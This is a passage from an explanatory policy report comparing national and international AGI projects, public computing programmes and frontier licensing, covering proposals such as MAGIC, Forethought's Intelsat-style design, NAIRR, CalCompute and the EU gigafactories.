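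The board would have the most power. The technical teams would have to present a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe, before training a model, after its main training, before using it inside the project and before giving it new permissions. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the four physicists who advised the committee considering the bomb's use had no vote.

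Hastings-Woodhouse gives a good reason to think such rules would hold up better in one project than in several companies. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one standard because it would have no domestic competitor. But the interviews only produced a design, and nobody has tested whether a board could keep refusing a president who demanded results.

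That would be hard. She concludes that researchers don't yet know how to write a sound safety case for models far more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to delay AGI, perhaps for a long time. A president who wanted the programme that the US-China commission recommended would be unlikely to accept the delay. A president could also start a project quickly with contracts, while the board would need a new law, so the project might be well under way before anyone had the power to stop it.

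### Politics and innovation

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of nationalization, including small public shareholdings. It argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that companies would then compete for political favour instead of customers. Its main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that the airlines had captured the agency so thoroughly that the government should abolish it.

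In a more recent and relevant case, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep open an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Steel is very different from AI, but the case shows a government using its power over a company for political ends soon after getting it. R Street fears that officials with similar influence over AI would use it to shape what models tell people, and notes that the government has already threatened broadcasters over their news coverage.

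Supporters of a national project have an answer to the objection that it would slow innovation. Aschenbrenner would reserve only the first development of superintelligence and its military uses for the government, and leave ordinary products to private firms. He points out that Boeing developed long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. And people who want frontier development to slow down won't mind if a bureaucracy slows it. R Street replies, in effect, that the United States would then lose its lead to other countries. This reply weakens the argument that a project would help beat China more than the argument that it would improve safety, though it weakens both if developers need a lead to have time for safety work.

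The answer on politics is weaker. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing her board like the one that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, which has five Senate-confirmed members, with at most three from one party. She would also restrict it to technical safety. That might protect decisions about testing, but the wider political establishment could still decide what the finished models were for, which was the subject of the quarrel with Anthropic. Supporters of AI nationalization have offered the Atomic Energy Commission as a model. It took over the bomb programme's plants and staff in 1946 and worked with private companies. The website OODA Loop makes a similar complaint about the commission's history and considers it a warning.

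### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race to superintelligence would cause the dangers it is meant to prevent. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs that make people want to race: that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other army, and that governments understand this and will act to survive.

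If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, since superintelligence might let the United States attack without fear of retaliation. China would then have a reason to strike data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Security good enough to stop China from keeping up by stealing the research would make an attack more tempting, and a project concentrated in a few secure sites is easier to hit.

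Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not act against a US national project, and see a problem with each. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its power supply and data centres would be too big to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would mean the race was very close. The project would then have no lead to use for safety work, and the main advantage of having one project would be gone.

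They add that a machine able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous if its makers lost control of it. It could give one country that advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even a project that succeeded could damage democracy at home, because the few people in charge of it would have as much power over Americans as over foreigners. Aschenbrenner reasonably replies that a chief executive with superintelligence could also stage a coup, and Katzke and Futerman's warning does apply to private companies as well as governments. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. But courts and legislators can restrain only what they know about, and they would know little about a project racing in secret. As Aschenbrenner notes, Congress didn't know about the original Manhattan Project.

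Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend that countries agree not to build superintelligence. They see the choice as a stag hunt, in which each country would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do so. In their made-up example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but their table swaps these two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. With the corrected payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

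That conclusion depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one who held back. By their own account, a government would regard being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes, so 0 looks too generous. The table keeps the payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, and changes the other two:

| Payoff for holding back while the rival races | Payoff to each side if both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
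|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −100 | 1 | 93% |
| −100 | −95 | 38% |

Someone who fears Chinese superintelligence but thinks a race would go fairly well is in the second row and would need near certainty before giving up a national project. Katzke and Futerman believe a race would be almost as bad as losing one, which puts them in the third row. Most of the disagreement over a national project is about which of these rows is closer to the truth, and nobody has good evidence about the numbers.

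Inspectors can help in any of these cases by raising each side's confidence. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to spot while it needs the world's largest data centres, but harder if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. The US-China commission asked only for speed in its recommendation, but a government could merge its developers for safety and open the merged project to inspection. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project would help it do so.

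## How would a jointly run international project work?

A national project would leave countries racing one another, so some researchers want several governments to build AGI together. The countries most likely to compete would then fund and supervise the same developer. Whether this ended the race would depend on who joined, who could stop the project, and how it treated everyone outside it.

### CERN, Intelsat and MAGIC

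Supporters often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives every member country one vote, requires a simple majority for most decisions, and has members pay according to their national income. It also requires the laboratory to publish its results and stay out of military work. Slovenia became CERN's 25th member in June 2025 (CERN, 2025).

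An AGI project could share costs as CERN does, but it would have trouble copying CERN's open publication and equal voting. Publishing its results would give the technology to everyone, including hostile governments. With one vote per country, the United States would have no more formal power than Slovenia. The project could also cost far more. Member countries are contributing about 1.23 billion Swiss francs to CERN in 2026, while a frontier data centre could require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

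Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, is a closer match because it built a commercial technology that also mattered strategically. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded it in 1964. Members invested in it and earned returns. Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States had about 60 percent of the votes at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent.

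But fourteen important kinds of decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans. If they held out for 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 percent, which Canada, Australia and Japan together held. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

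Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory with a legal monopoly on training the largest AI models. Member countries would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computation, and cloud computing companies would refuse jobs above that limit. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, which was already on sale. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups at a heavily guarded site, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

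MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving them safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This partly answers the objection that a dangerous AI would be just as dangerous if an international body built it. But nobody knows how to prove such models safe, and Hausenloy et al. admit there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind.

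They also cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. The project hid its work from the public, but Belfield points out that Klaus Fuchs and other spies were passing secrets to the Soviet Union, the project's most important rival.

| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly European countries | The United States and its allies, with others free to join | Perhaps led by the United States and China, and open to all |
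| Votes | One per country | By use of the system | Not specified |
| Money | Contributions based on national income | Investments that earn returns | Support from members, with no formula |
| Secrecy | Must publish results | Members share inventions and technical data | Strict, with checks before sharing research even with members |

### Intelsat for AGI

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, is the most detailed attempt to design a joint project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, calls the series work in progress and doesn't plan to develop most of it further. The central note is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the philosopher MacAskill (2026) also posted online as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*.

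The main reason to prefer several governments to one is the fear of dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might be able to disarm every army, which would make it a world government in effect. If a single government controlled the project and became authoritarian, nobody could stop it, but in a joint project the other governments might be able to. Countries that pooled their resources could also gain a bigger lead over competitors, giving them more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But a joint project might be slower to make decisions and harder to protect from spies.

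The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. The nine have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to everyone else but doubts that the United States would accept a more representative arrangement.

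Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10% | Not clear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners.

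The plain-English draft treaty attached to the note is weaker because it leaves out the condition about founders. The effect depends on how members count the votes. If every share counts towards the total, the founders together have 67 percent, just over two-thirds, so almost any one of them could block a major decision until other countries joined. If only shares with votes count, and companies buy the whole 23 percent, the United States holds at least 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone.

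The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. Under the draft treaty, anyone else in a member country would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up the development of more AI. The project should therefore have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at this or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train very large models for cancer screening or forecasting. They would lose less money than under a monopoly on all large training runs, and countries outside the project would have less reason to start their own.

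A reader asked how anyone could draw this line. The problem is serious because a model that programs well is also useful for building AI. Forethought compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without listing every kind of fraud. But fraud usually involves intent to deceive, whereas a company could give a model the forbidden ability by accident. Someone else might also add that ability later by retraining a permitted model.

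Members would replace the treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat began in a similar way in 1964, when America's allies accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate. New agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent from 1973. The founders had expected the American technical lead to shrink. An American lead in AGI might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States may then be less willing to make such a promise. Five years could also be far too long if superintelligence arrived soon after AGI.

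### A partnership that gets the chips first

Belfield's plan, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, gives the United States even more control. It proposes a public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get different levels of access, but admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

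The partnership would first promise to buy the next generation of advanced chips. It would use them to train one frontier model and, if that went well, build larger data centres in stages. Chip companies could later sell their most advanced products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership for a set period. After training, the partnership could pass the chips on to licensed companies and public bodies.

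Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but they would struggle to compete without the newest chips. They could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. This control over the chip supply would change the structure of the market. Belfield recognises that the plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, which he warns would concentrate power and could stifle different approaches to AI.

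Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He places the allied project first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and they depend on allies having real influence. Yet he expects the US government to consult allies but make the final decisions, and allies may leave if they disagree.

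### China and the countries left out

The plans differ most in how they treat China:

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Could help to lead it | Could join and vote, but not as a founder | Excluded, though inspections are possible |
| Other outsiders | Free to join. Those that refuse lose access to advanced chips | Share in the benefits if they limit their own training. Otherwise they lose all AI-related trade | Benefits left for future negotiation |

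Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in making chips, to make China more likely to join. The draft treaty would also give China a practical reason to join, because it lets member countries buy frontier chips. Non-member countries that followed the rules would get cheap access to some models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent shareholding.

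That shareholding would be small for most countries. Half of it would be divided equally among about 190 countries, giving each roughly 0.03 percent of the project, and the other half would be divided by population. Even so, a tiny fraction of an AGI monopoly could be worth a great deal to a poor country. The promise about sovereignty would be less reliable, because a country with no vote and no AGI could not enforce it.

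Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of spying is too high. He would keep China behind by restricting its access to chips, then reassure it by sharing test results and perhaps allowing inspections. Inspections might well do little to reassure China, since the project would be designed to keep it permanently behind.

### Why would the United States join?

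Intelsat shows that a leading country may choose to share a technology it could build alone. The United States committed to sharing before consulting its allies. It wanted to win a quick victory in the space race, gain influence in developing countries, and prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would mainly serve rich countries. This is a rare case of a government changing an industry's structure before the leading company could settle it.

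The reasons to cooperate on AGI are different. Allies could share the cost and provide skilled researchers, and the United States depends on them for chips and for the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced ones. In theory they could refuse to supply an American project, but Belfield doubts they would, since allies in East Asia rely on the United States for defence against China.

Forethought admits that many of the threats allies might make are "far outside the current realm of likelihood". It expects an agreement to be more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly, but thinks they probably won't. Leaders who expected superintelligence would be willing to offer more for their allies' help, but they might also be less willing to give anyone else a veto.

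Voting rules could decide whether major powers join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough review, presents the International Seabed Authority as a warning. The Authority refused to give larger countries more votes, and the United States stayed out, though American senators had other objections too. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is more encouraging because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. But fusion research offers much less military advantage than AGI might.

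### Who could stop it?

A joint project would do little for safety if its members could not halt it. The MAGIC proposal has the strictest rule, which stops work unless the scientists can show that the next step is safe. But it doesn't specify who would judge the evidence, and governments that had spent billions would have a strong reason to accept weak evidence.

Forethought would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and split the key so that at least six founders would be needed to unlock them. These measures should prevent the United States from seizing the finished AGI, though they might fail if American forces took over a data centre while the model was running, and therefore unlocked.

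Kill switches would let one frightened or blackmailed leader shut down the project, and would give hackers nine governments to attack. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the central note, says that the United States might reject kill switches. It suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The draft treaty includes neither kill switches nor divided weights.

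The treaty also largely lets the United States decide whether to pause training. Stopping a training run is not on the list of major decisions, though releasing a model is. Two-thirds of the votes would be needed to agree on a safety policy, which could require a pause in certain circumstances. In any other situation, the United States could use its majority to continue.

In Belfield's partnership, the data centres would be in the United States and under American guard. An ally that objected could withdraw its money and refuse to supply parts for the next data centre, but it could not switch off the current one.

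### One project or one larger competitor?

Like a national project, any of these plans could end the race among the companies that joined. But the prospect of a monopoly could make them race harder beforehand, because the company that was ahead when governments signed the treaty would be most likely to win the contract. Hiring several companies would reduce this pressure, although they might then compete inside the project.

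The race between countries would continue unless China joined or agreed to limits. In Gan's model, cutting the number of racing developers from three to two reduced the danger much less than a common speed rule did. Merging the Western companies while a Chinese developer kept racing would therefore bring only a modest part of the possible benefit, unless the merged project was far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

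Forethought wants the project to have such a lead, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and thinks the extra control is worth it. But China might see the project only as a much larger American-led effort, and respond with one of its own or with the sabotage that Katzke and Futerman fear a national project would provoke.

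Belfield argues that a joint project would give China less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the United States could not easily persuade its allies to help in secret. This argument is more convincing for Forethought's plan, in which allies hold part of the key, than for Belfield's own. Under his plan, the United States controls the data centres and makes the decisions, so it might be able to hide a planned attack from its allies, who then could not warn China.

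### Reception

None of these plans had become a treaty by December 2026. Belfield noted in 2024 that the European Commission was reportedly considering spending up to €100 billion on CERN-inspired AI research, but a European programme would add another developer without bringing the American ones together. In the United States, the best-known official proposal was for a national project to beat China.

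Forethought's central note drew two comments from readers of its newsletter, one of whom suggested the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, as a home for the project. In the newsletter version, the note's author says he has become less sure about an international project, because he now expects AI's improvement of its own software to be less dramatic and now thinks it more likely that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. He still tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, and thinks it is worth having a design ready in case a sudden shock makes governments want such a project.

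## What can public AI laboratories and public computing power do beside private firms?

A national or international project would take over the work of private developers. A *public option* would leave them in business and add a publicly run laboratory, model or computing service beside them. Governments already offer researchers computing time, and Swiss universities have built a public model. A public laboratory at the frontier exists mainly as a proposal. Each would change a different part of the competition:

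| Public option | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for researchers | Who can afford to study and test AI | The number of frontier developers, their owners and the prize for winning |
| A publicly built model | How far users depend on private companies | The race at the frontier, unless the model is nearly as good as the best private ones |
| A public frontier laboratory | The number of frontier developers, and who owns one of them | The private developers' owners and profits, though the newcomer might affect their speed |

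### Computing time for researchers

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives university researchers access to computers, data and models owned by public bodies and private companies. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot, and GovExec (2026) reported that the foundation was making it permanent. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk.

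The programme divides its computing power among many users, so each gets little. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for public computing in California, puts the pilot's capacity at about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If all 900 used it at once, each would have fewer than six chips. The new $35 million is for coordination, training and a website, so it won't add much computing power.

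Under California's plan, by contrast, the public would own the computers. CalCompute would be a cloud computing cluster, preferably housed at the University of California. It first appeared in SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then in SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", but the CalCompute provision takes effect only if the state funds it.

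StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that CalCompute was missing from California's state budget after a review in May. Its supporters then organised a consortium with the responsible agency's approval, and they expect to report by 1 January 2027 on what computing power California has and who needs more. The nonprofit behind this work, also called CalCompute, has been asking for donations. New York is further along with Empire AI, a $400 million university consortium.

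### Switzerland's public model

In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published the model's weights, training data and methods, so other researchers can check how they made it. Most companies that let people download their models do not publish the training data.

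The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion), less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a usable model and be open about it. It gives a school or a government office an alternative to a private supplier, but it gives OpenAI and Google no reason to change their plans.

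### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is planning on a much larger scale. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centres where European companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run models. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each, and three would have at least 100,000 each. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that together they would more than double the EU's computing power for AI.

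The plan is supposed to cost about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Most of the public share is uncertain because it depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not agreed on. Open Future, a think tank that supports public AI, found that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states were expected to match.

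The gigafactories would also be less public than NAIRR or CalCompute, because industry would lead the consortia that build and run them, and governments would pay for computing time. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, describes public funding as an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky for everyone else. A public customer can decide who uses the computing time it buys, but it doesn't control what other customers train.

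Bidding has been slow. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed the deadline from 12 November to 3 December because it had received no bids. The original deadline was still three weeks away, and bidders often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that nobody was interested. In November the EU postponed the deadline for one of the two groups of sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to approve the money. The EU hopes to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months.

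American companies spend far more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend €30 billion ($34 billion in DW's 2026 conversion) in about 17 days. Their budgets also cover ordinary cloud services and, at Amazon, warehouses, so the gap in AI spending alone is somewhat smaller.

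The EU could still train a large model if it concentrated its resources. If 100,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, they would do about 3 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, roughly 15 times GPT-4's training compute. But one developer would need the whole site for those three months, and the plan is to share it among many users. A frontier developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and its rivals will probably be training much larger models by the time the sites open in 2028.

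The plan should therefore help European companies build and adapt good models, but it is a poor way to create a public frontier laboratory. Even if one laboratory got the entire €30 billion, Meta, the smallest spender of the four, would spend as much in about three months.

### Does public computing subsidise private suppliers?

Much of the money for public computing goes to the companies that already dominate the industry. Virtually every AI chip in European data centres comes from a few suppliers outside the EU, according to *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a European Commission presentation (Ceccarelli, 2026). European.cloud (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip makers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. If chips make up half the cost of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, about €15 billion will go to such companies. Open Future's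 *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the plan as "public money as guaranteed demand".

NAIRR is even closer to the industry, because OpenAI and Microsoft are among its partners. A researcher looking for faults in OpenAI's models might have to rely on OpenAI's help.

Supporters reply that public bodies can't do this alone yet. NSF says NAIRR's more than 25 private partners enabled research that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. European officials expect the public purchases to attract twice as much private money, and they want to develop European chips.

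The subsidy argument is weak as an objection about racing. If €15 billion goes to chip makers, that is only about 2 percent of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. A payment to Nvidia also doesn't give OpenAI money to train a model, and if chips are scarce, public buyers may leave slightly fewer for frontier developers. The argument is stronger as an objection about independence, because a public service that depends on a few companies for its equipment or models can't easily offend them. CalCompute would avoid renting from a private cloud, but it would still need those companies' chips.

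### How much of the case for public AI is about safety?

Supporters of public AI mostly argue that the technology has become too important to leave to a few companies. Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute consortium, told StateScoop that "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology". Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, calls computing power "the highway system of the AI revolution" on the UC CalCompute Coalition's website. The coalition says Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the world's cloud market, and that many universities, startups and charities can't afford their prices.

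Public computing power can also make public institutions less dependent on private firms. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, quotes a Commission report that lists foreign access to European data and interruptions to service as risks if Europe keeps relying on American cloud companies. California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop their own AI network, which they say would cost a fraction of what companies charge. But public institutions don't always choose independence, even when it is available. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the University of California made another deal with OpenAI in November while it was considering alternatives.

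These would be good reasons for public AI even if nobody feared a catastrophe. Acting on some of them might increase the danger, because cheaper computing power helps people build more capable models as well as test them. NAIRR's official goals include speeding up AI as well as improving its security and advancing *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model.

The highway comparison also leaves out much of what worries AI safety researchers. A highway is dangerous mainly because of how people drive on it, whereas a model may have dangerous abilities before anyone uses it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly objects that laws treating AI as infrastructure tend to focus on how people use a system, by which point its developer has already settled its design and abilities.

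Independent testing is the clearest safety benefit. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended a publicly owned CalCompute where outside researchers could test advanced models and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verification organisations would help fund it. Romo supports the idea and thinks safety is very important, but he called it "such a small aspect of what we're talking about".

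Testing could affect the race if it made careless releases less profitable. If public researchers found a fault within days and customers left, firm A in the original example might earn less by releasing early than if both firms waited. Public testers would need a right of access as well as chips, because the most capable models are closed and their developers decide who can examine them. Testing after release would come too late for a fault that causes a catastrophe immediately.

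### A cautious laboratory at the frontier

The safety argument for a public frontier laboratory is more direct, because a cautious public competitor sometimes improves welfare in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. According to UChicago Harris, a government project designed to put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

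The earlier example of a race for a prize nobody should want shows one way this could happen. In that example, winning was worth −20 to a firm and losing −80, so each firm raced because it would be 60 better off winning than losing.

Now add a public laboratory whose AGI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, instead of 40 percent. A disaster costs every firm 200, so losing to this laboratory is worth −20, the same as winning. A firm that expected to lose only to the public laboratory would have no reason to hurry. But it might also lose to a private rival, so its incentive depends on which competitor is likely to beat it:

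| Chance that the winner is the public laboratory, if the firm loses | Value of losing | Gain from winning instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −80 | 60 |
| 10% | −74 | 54 |
| 50% | −50 | 30 |
| 100% | −20 | 0 |

If the public laboratory were as dangerous as the private firms, the gain from winning would stay at 60 in every row. The laboratory would then be one more racer, which increases the danger in Gan's model.

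To slow its rivals in this way, the public laboratory has to be much safer than they are and still have a real chance of winning. These requirements conflict because safety work uses chips and staff that could otherwise speed up development. A laboratory with a 10 percent chance of winning barely changes the private firms' incentives. The public laboratory would probably need more computing power than a private rival to be both careful and competitive, and Europe's entire gigafactory plan would not pay for that.

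A public laboratory's rivals would also have to believe that it would stay cautious. A government might order even a careful laboratory to hurry when a foreign competitor moved ahead. The EU already justifies spending on AI by the need to catch up with the United States and China, and American officials justify NAIRR partly by the need for American leadership in science and technology. A laboratory founded for such reasons would find it hard to convince anyone that it was willing to fall behind.

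The example also assumes that private firms don't mind who wins, as long as there is no disaster. A Chinese developer might fear an American government laboratory more than an American company, and would then have a stronger reason to race. American executives who distrust their government might react the same way.

A public laboratory could have a legal duty to take account of the harm to society as well as its own losses, an advantage that a cautious private firm lacks. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain when developers consider both. In one of their results, two evenly matched firms both pause while their models are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race once the models are further ahead. This suggests that a public laboratory would have more influence if it reached the frontier early, although Fudenberg and Koh study only profit-seeking firms.

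No existing programme tests the idea. The UChicago Harris article says Switzerland is "advancing a similar model", but Apertus, the Swiss public language model, is far too small to threaten a private developer's chance of winning. In a fair test, a government would fund a frontier laboratory and let it fall behind when its scientists asked for more time.

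## Does licensing frontier developers reduce risk or protect incumbents?

Under *frontier licensing*, a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing one of the most capable models. Supporters want to stop dangerous models before anyone can use them. Critics expect licences to keep out new competitors and protect the companies that already lead.

### How a licence would work

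A licensing law needs a trigger that determines who must apply, such as training compute, a dangerous ability found in testing, or the company's revenue or spending. Compute is easy to estimate before training begins, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms that may not be able to comply. Many thresholds also failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would therefore regulate whole companies instead of single models.

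The applicant then has to provide evidence, probably a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Hastings-Woodhouse wanted from a national project. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that regulators could use a safety case to check whether a developer meets their requirements. Nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines are already regulated in a similar way. CFG, a European think tank, found that government agencies in these industries commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies must show that their products meet it.

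Finally, a licensing scheme needs someone to decide whether to grant each licence, and a penalty large enough to deter firms from releasing without one. In the first example of firms A and B, A gained 5 by releasing early while B waited. If the expected penalty for releasing without a licence were more than 5, both firms would wait.

People often use the word "licensing" for weaker rules. The main difference is what happens when the government is unhappy with a model:

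| Rule | What the developer must do | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government who it is and what it builds | No |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results, and report accidents | No |
| Audit | Let an outsider check whether it keeps to its plans | No |
| Advisory evaluation | Let an agency test the model before release | No, though the developer may have to wait for the tests |
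| Recall power | Withdraw a model when ordered to | Only after release |
| Licence | Show that the model is safe enough, and wait for approval | Yes, and the model stays unreleased until the agency acts |

### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects below that level. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and led the industry, so critics suspected him of trying to keep out competitors.

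In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly once they are out. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, with licences as one option. CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* uses the paper as its example of an academic proposal, but Anderljung's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

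Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework in September. Under it, an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as well as companies using AI for risky purposes such as face recognition. Licensed companies would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body's staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

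Congress did not adopt the framework. By May 2025, Altman had changed his mind and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

### What the states enacted

California, New York and Illinois chose disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, describe their safety tests when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

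New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

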